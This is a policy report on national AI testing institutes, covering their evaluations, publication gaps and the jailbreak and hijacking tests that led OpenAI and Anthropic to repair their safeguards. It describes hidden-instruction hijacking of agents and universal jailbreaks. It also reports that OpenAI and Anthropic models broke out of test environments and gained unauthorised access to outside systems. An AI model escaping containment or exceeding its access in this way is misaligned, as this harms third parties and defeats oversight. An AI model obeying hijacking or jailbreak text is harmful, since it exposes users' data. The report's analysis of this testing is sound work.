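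Some tests that AISI's blog does not report are known from other sources. According to Anthropic, as quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its US counterpart. Google DeepMind also gave AISI early access to Gemini 3.

The government does not publish a list of tests, so it is impossible to say exactly how much is missing. According to Parallel Parliament, ministers were still using the figure of "over 30 models" in 2026, although AISI has since reported on several newer ones. The government said the Trends Report would become a regular publication, but AISI's blog listed no second edition by late November 2026.

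Biology is the largest gap in AISI's published findings. AISI withheld its biology findings from both joint reports in 2024 and anonymised the results in the Trends Report. Its 2026 blog posts on named frontier models are about cyber ability and behaviour. Biology is also the subject where a government tester's access to secret knowledge should add most.

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. In the same answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible. AISI has also said it withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse.

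Security is a convincing reason to withhold test questions, working jailbreaks and detailed findings about weapons. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a list of the models tested, with dates, because the list would help an attacker very little once a model is public. The commercial argument is stronger before a launch, when the list could reveal a company's plans. After launch, withholding the list mainly spares developers an unflattering comparison.

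## What did the US centre deliver, and why did it stop publishing?

The US centre has published guidance for developers, work on the security of AI agents and several evaluations of Chinese models, but very little about the American models that companies let it test. In June 2026, according to press reports, Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports while the government set up a new testing process led by other agencies. Two assessments of Chinese models still came out in July, and one of them was still the featured news on the centre's page in late November.

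### Guidance and agent security

The centre's early work was mostly advice. In 2024 it published draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks from their models, and a second draft followed.

The US centre also worked on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, an agent asked to summarise a web page might follow a command hidden in the page and send the user's private data to the attacker. NIST describes this as a key area for the centre. The centre published a post on how to improve tests for hijacking and later used such tests on Chinese models.

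The other work that NIST lists for the centre up to May 2026 is quite technical. One report argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for analysing their results, which would help with small samples like the ten-attempt tests described earlier. Another collects what practitioners know about monitoring AI systems after release. The centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. That could matter more than the guidance, because a buyer can reject a product, a power the centre lacks. There is still little public evidence of how many developers follow the guidance or whether any agency has changed its purchasing.

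### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the centre to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The centre began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn many users to Chinese AI that year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

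Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved on eight benchmarks. The scores come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
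| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on all eight. The gap was 33.5 points on Cybench but only 1.2 on MMLU-Pro.

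The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

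The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes the hacking and security results, but it's too strong for the rest. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the table, and it beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six.

The claim that DeepSeek was also more expensive needs similar care. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. The comparison is reasonable for a customer who wants the cheapest model that can do a job. But the headline that DeepSeek lagged in both performance and cost combines results from different American models, with the largest leading on performance and a small one costing less.

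The jailbreak result is useful to a company choosing a model for a task such as customer service, but less useful for judging the risk of deliberate misuse, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

### Kimi, DeepSeek V4 and GLM

Later evaluations were more favourable to Chinese developers. In December 2025 the centre judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model's political censorship was stronger in Chinese, in which it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with about 7% in English.

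The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is its best public example of a government tester correcting a company's claims about its own product. DeepSeek reported results that matched those of American models released about two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind.

The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, so private tests are harder to game. The centre had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

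To combine the scores, the centre borrowed a method from exam research called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task that exactly matches its ability. The centre reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

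The eight-month figure still depends on the centre's choices. The centre gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and a different mix would give a different lag. It also limited each hacking task to one million tokens, weighted by token type. AISI, which counts tokens differently, has found that models solve some hacking tasks only with tens of millions of tokens, so the American test may have understated every model's hacking ability.

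DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. The centre published this seven months after Lutnick promoted the opposite finding about DeepSeek's older models, which is decent evidence that politics did not dictate its results.

The next assessment, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

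The last new assessment was a joint one with AISI. On AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests based on flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) calls the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

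### The unpublished evaluations

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had published reports devoted to about seven models: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested with AISI in 2024, and five Chinese models. If each model counts as one evaluation, more than 30 were unpublished.

The unpublished share may be even larger. NIST gave the figure of 40 while describing the centre's agreements with developers, but the centre doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight Chinese models. If the total covers only work under those agreements, it excludes the tests of Chinese models, and the public has seen two of more than 40.

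The centre also stopped publishing reports devoted to American models well before anyone told it to stop publishing. The last, on o1, came out in December 2024. After that, American models appeared in its reports only as points of comparison. Readers can therefore learn a lot about DeepSeek's weaknesses, but not what the centre found when it tested unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The change of mission in June 2025

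The centre focused on China after its name and mission changed. When Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name on 3 June 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He also said the centre would make sure AI systems remained secure. Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory and saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

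MacKenzie was more hopeful and described the change as the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. He was mostly right about the work, which changed less than what the centre told the public. The centre kept testing models and signed new agreements with developers, although Axios had expected it to move from AI safety to accelerating AI.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, but he held the post for only four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

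His successor, Chris Fall, had a more conventional background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary. He resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. But NIST had called Fall "director" in May, and in an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both men. It is therefore unclear whether Fall left voluntarily.

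Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre still did not have one.

The White House had also gained a say in running the centre. Reuters, summarising a report by The Information, said that about six months before October Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

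### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in June that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing its reports. The story came a week after Trump signed his executive order on early access to frontier models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the centre was to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, but would probably keep testing models internally.

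The order gave important testing work to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

The two main explanations for the pause are security and rivalry within the administration. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report could show an attacker which model to use and for what. As for the rivalry, the Wall Street Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that the centre was already doing.

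Security concerns could justify withholding particular findings, but they don't explain a general halt very well. AISI had already published Mythos Preview's results on a simulated network attack in April, and in July the centre helped publish the average score of the best American models on the same test. Rivalry, or at least a wish to control the government's message while the new process took shape, fits the timing better. Neither explanation is established, and both could be true.

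Members of both parties objected. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, and did not object to classified testing.

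Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, mainly about Chinese propaganda (Khanna, 2026). The centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and content manipulation in Chinese models, though its duties under the AI Action Plan included publishing such evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September.

The June order probably did not cause that omission, because NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published a month earlier, already covered only capabilities and cost. The omission is also hard to justify on security grounds, since knowing how often a chatbot repeats party slogans is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

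### Closer to the White House

The president's switch to the term "super intelligence" gave the centre its third name. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported on 30 September that Trump would make the switch official and that he backed industry self-regulation. The same day, NIST updated its general AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now called *Super intelligence*.

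On 12 October, Reuters relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could be the same plan at a later stage, or a looser arrangement.

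Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some evidence supports the hopeful view. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor part in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall took part in technical discussions, and his office seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. Kratsios also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

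The critics have stronger evidence about independence. If The Information's account is right, the two White House officials were already co-managing the centre when it lost its right to publish, and one of them helped give the instruction. There is no example yet of the White House changing a test result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did, because the centre publishes nothing.

### What the centre can do without publishing

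A testing body can be useful without publishing its results. It can warn a developer about a flaw before release, tell ministers what a model can do, or help an agency decide whether to buy it. A company may also be more willing to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if the results will stay private. The US centre's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and it runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government who give feedback on national security tests.

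The centre's role in the classified work is less clear. NIST describes the centre's job as leading unclassified evaluations, and the executive order assigned the classified hacking tests to other agencies. The centre may supply much of the expertise for those tests, or very little. It can still support public work through partners, as it did with the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October.

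The little evidence available from outside the centre is discouraging. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the centre. This is weak evidence that the centre found nothing, since its findings may be classified or the companies may have left them out. The comparison is also uneven, because AISI has more than three times as many staff.

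The government has kept the rules for the new process private too. It finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. In May, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

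Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the centre has prevented serious harm or written reports that nobody used. They would need to know at least which models it tested, what it recommended and whether anyone acted on it. Congress could ask for that in a classified briefing, which would let someone outside the administration check the work without making dangerous details public.

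## What did the other national institutes and their joint network produce?

The best-documented work of the other institutes is on how to test AI. It consists of methods, guidance and shared experiments, mostly with unnamed models. Unlike the other institutes, the European Union's AI Office has legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. By 6 December it had sent questions to more than 30 companies but had not announced an evaluation or a fine.

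### The national institutes

Most of these bodies are part of an existing ministry, agency or university. The French and Chinese ones are closer to partnerships between existing organisations.

| Body | Started or announced | Form | In the International Network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Yes |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Part of the European Commission | Yes |
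| Singapore | May 2024 | A centre at Nanyang Technological University | Yes |
| Canada | November 2024 | Part of the federal industry department | Yes |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state-funded research institute, ETRI | Yes |
| India | January 2025 | Part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, with work spread across research centres | No |
| France | January 2025 | A partnership of public bodies with no separate legal status | Yes |
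| China | February 2025 | An association of existing research organisations | No |
| Australia | By May 2026 | Part of the federal industry department | Yes |

Singapore has done the most visible work in the group. It helped lead two of the network's joint tests, and it used Moonshot, a Singaporean tool for evaluating models, to run half of the July 2025 test. In July 2026 its institute published an essay on testing a whole AI system, such as a customer service agent, instead of only the model inside it. This advice is useful because most businesses buy systems, and Britain's AISI and the US centre have given the topic less attention.

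Japan's institute issued guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in September 2024. In February 2025 it led a test of models in different languages with Singapore and Britain, and the network published the results as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

South Korea and France each added their own experiments to the July 2025 test. The Korean institute compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones generally behaved more safely, with one exception that may have been a grading error. The French institute, INESIA, rewrote the instructions for the model that graded the answers, so that testers could distinguish an agent that refused to do harm from one that tried and failed.

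Canada's institute helped fund AISI's Alignment Project. In July 2026 it also published an essay arguing that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their purpose and methods, and withhold only sensitive details such as jailbreaks and weapons data. Neither AISI nor the US centre meets that standard.

Australia took part in the 2025 tests before it had an institute. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency. The new institute has had little time to produce work of its own.

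India and China are outside the network, so its reports are no guide to what their bodies have produced.

### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

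For the first year, the AI Office could discuss these duties with companies but could not enforce them. That changed on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out which article of the Act gives which power:

| Article | Power | Announced use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
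| 93 | Require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover | None |

A company with €20 billion in annual sales could face a fine of up to €600 million. Developers may worry more about the power to withdraw a model from the market.

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This is a sensible way to get information from a company that wants to cooperate, but outsiders will see little of the AI Office's work unless a dialogue fails and the Office uses those powers.

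The AI Office has few people for the job. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 worked in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff but lacks the AI Office's legal powers.

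Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, but part-time advisers can't replace staff who run tests. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

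### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models also received questions about their extra duties. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, but did not name them (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

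Two incidents from the summer then gave the AI Office a harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

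The Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

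Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

AISI warned in October that risks now emerge during development, before any release. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the AI Office's strongest powers will apply too late to address those risks.

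The AI Office also depends on companies to report what goes wrong. Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company, but it could miss unreported incidents that nobody outside a company notices.

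In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders, asking them to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for more capacity to check those declarations. This point is stronger than the call for fines, because a developer can answer a questionnaire accurately and still have misjudged its model, which only a test would show.

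The AI Office may also find it hard to get a model to test. Since August it has been able to demand access instead of waiting for an offer like the one for Mythos, which the EU lost in June. But if a developer's own government forbade it to comply, the developer would have to break either that government's law or the EU's. The AI Office has not yet put any developer in that position.

### From Seoul to the renamed network

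Governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety in a statement at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. On 21 November, they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The same ten still belonged to it in July 2026.

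Members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on measurement.

The network's purpose changed along with its name. In 2024 the members described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety and reduce harm. By 2026 they wrote of building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI. Good measurement serves both aims, and a narrower technical agenda may have helped keep the United States in the group after its institute dropped "safety" from its name.

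In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. The promised guidance followed in July, when they met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software or another model can grade. It tells them to:

- define precisely what they want to measure before they choose a test
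- check that the test is not so easy that all the best models get similar scores
- consider whether the model saw the questions during training
- compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

The guidance is sound for a company or a new testing body, but it leaves out most of the work that makes AISI useful. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous things, or tests of how a model tends to behave. Nor does it explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. The network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. Its members plan to work on agents next.

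The guidance also builds heavily on an existing NIST document, so the network contributed less than the guidance's length suggests. The network mainly added advice for outside evaluators, especially on how to draw out a model's full ability.

### A joint test of AI agents

The network's third joint test, in July 2025, is the best example of its members working together. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), came out the following January. Nine members took part in the test: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States did not take part, although the cyber tests used software from its centre.

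Singapore led one half, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. It gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

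Two other models graded each attempt, and so did people who knew the language. By the human grades, the larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest language | 33% | 14% |
| Highest language | 57% | 35% |

The larger model's 54% failure rate covers more than dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and a more capable model could score higher without being more careful.

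The differences between languages are also uncertain. Each model attempted each task only once per language, and with 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Some translations were faulty and occasionally made the tools fail. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages, which is a reasonable conclusion from such noisy data.

### Would different laboratories get the same result?

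The fraud and privacy tests could not answer this directly, because Singapore ran all the main ones. They did show that two institutes could run the same agent on the same tasks and publish quite different scores if they chose different graders. One grading model's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The grading models were usually more lenient than people. For example, when an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, they classed the request as harmless.

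Human graders also disagreed with one another. Some saw harm where others saw none, for instance when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to judge.

Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. In this half, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia all tested two open-source models on 40 professional-level challenges from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. The institutes began with the same tools, ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed different settings to see how much they mattered.

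Most of the changes tested had little effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of test had the largest effect, with both models doing much worse on Cybench.

This is mildly encouraging, because small differences in setup may not prevent institutes from comparing results. But it is not a proper replication, because the main statistical analysis had no term for which institute ran each test. It therefore could not separate the effect of the institute from the effect of the setting that the institute had changed.

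The results also showed why a single attempt is a poor basis for comparison. One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the group saw little benefit in going from five to ten.

That advice may not suit stronger models or harder tasks. The two models gained almost nothing from tokens beyond the first million, and doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped even the model that kept running out of tokens. If all the institutes had set the same budget in 2025, their results would have been comparable, but AISI's later tests suggest that it would have been far too small for the best models of 2026.

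### Does the network divide the work?

The network's members did more than exchange documents. Joint testing helps when the work depends on local knowledge. Singapore could not easily have judged Kiswahili or Telugu answers by itself, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. In the hacking half of the exercise, Kenya, Canada and South Korea analysed results that other members had produced.

There is much less evidence that members divide up the testing of frontier models. Seah and colleagues state that results and model capabilities were not the main focus of their exercise. It relied largely on public tests, and the half on hacking used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need special access. AISI and the US centre worked as a pair when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3.

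Scholars saw the imbalance early. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the network arguably the main concrete effort at international coordination, but it was published before the San Francisco launch, so it could assess only the plan. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (March 2025) already treats cooperation largely as a question of what two well-connected institutes should share with the others.

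Members have good reasons to be careful about sharing test results. A developer that lets one institute test an unreleased model has not agreed to let nine others see the results, and details of a dangerous ability become harder to protect as more people have them. But institutes without access to the results must rely on public summaries, which often leave out the model's name.

The network's main products at the July 2026 meeting were again documents. Besides the guidance, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the essays from Singapore and Canada and one from France on what to test when money and time are short. The members could learn more from a simple replication, in which several institutes test the same model on the same tasks without seeing one another's scores, and then publish all the scores.

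## Did developers change their models or release plans because of the tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired safeguards after AISI or the US centre broke them, and both institutes have publicly backed the companies' accounts. No developer is publicly known to have delayed, limited or cancelled a release because of an institute's result. The closest cases, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, resulted from the companies' own tests and fears.

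### Two repairs, from finding to retest

The best evidence is from 12 September 2025, when both companies described their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers a separate project with each institute.

The US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a customer's behalf. Its staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under some conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and pose as the customer on websites where the customer had logged in.

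The centre's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from using the flaws. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the centre's report. OpenAI does not mention a retest by the centre.

AISI's project with OpenAI did include retests. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

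AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain the classifiers that flag harmful content. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that beat the whole system, but they had become much harder to develop unnoticed. Developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

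Anthropic made a deeper change by restructuring its safeguards. It had let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness rather than block only that jailbreak. Anthropic gives no figures for how much harder the new version was to break.

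Both institutes backed the companies' accounts but left the details to the companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomed the companies' posts on the day they came out, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on 25 September and credited the US centre's work with "concrete security improvements". AISI's judgement that the safeguards became substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post, not in AISI's own. All four organisations also had an interest in presenting the work as a success. But an institute would be unlikely to endorse an account of its own tests that it knew to be false, so the repairs very probably happened.

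### Repairs under pressure in 2026

The next year, AISI spent six hours attacking GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. But AISI could not check whether the final version worked. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said this was because of a problem with how OpenAI had configured that version.

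OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the model's safeguards as the company's "strongest set" to date. That may be true, but it only compares them with the safeguards on OpenAI's earlier models, and AISI's failed retest did not establish whether the repair stopped the jailbreak.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers AISI's tests of the model's behaviour, how easily people can monitor it, and its safeguards. According to the safeguards section, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch, and released the model even though AISI expected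 further testing to turn up similar ones.

The same document contains a rare clue about what OpenAI would have found without AISI. The company used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to roughly 1,000 chips running for 29 days, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best attack it found, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and none after OpenAI added more protections. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch.

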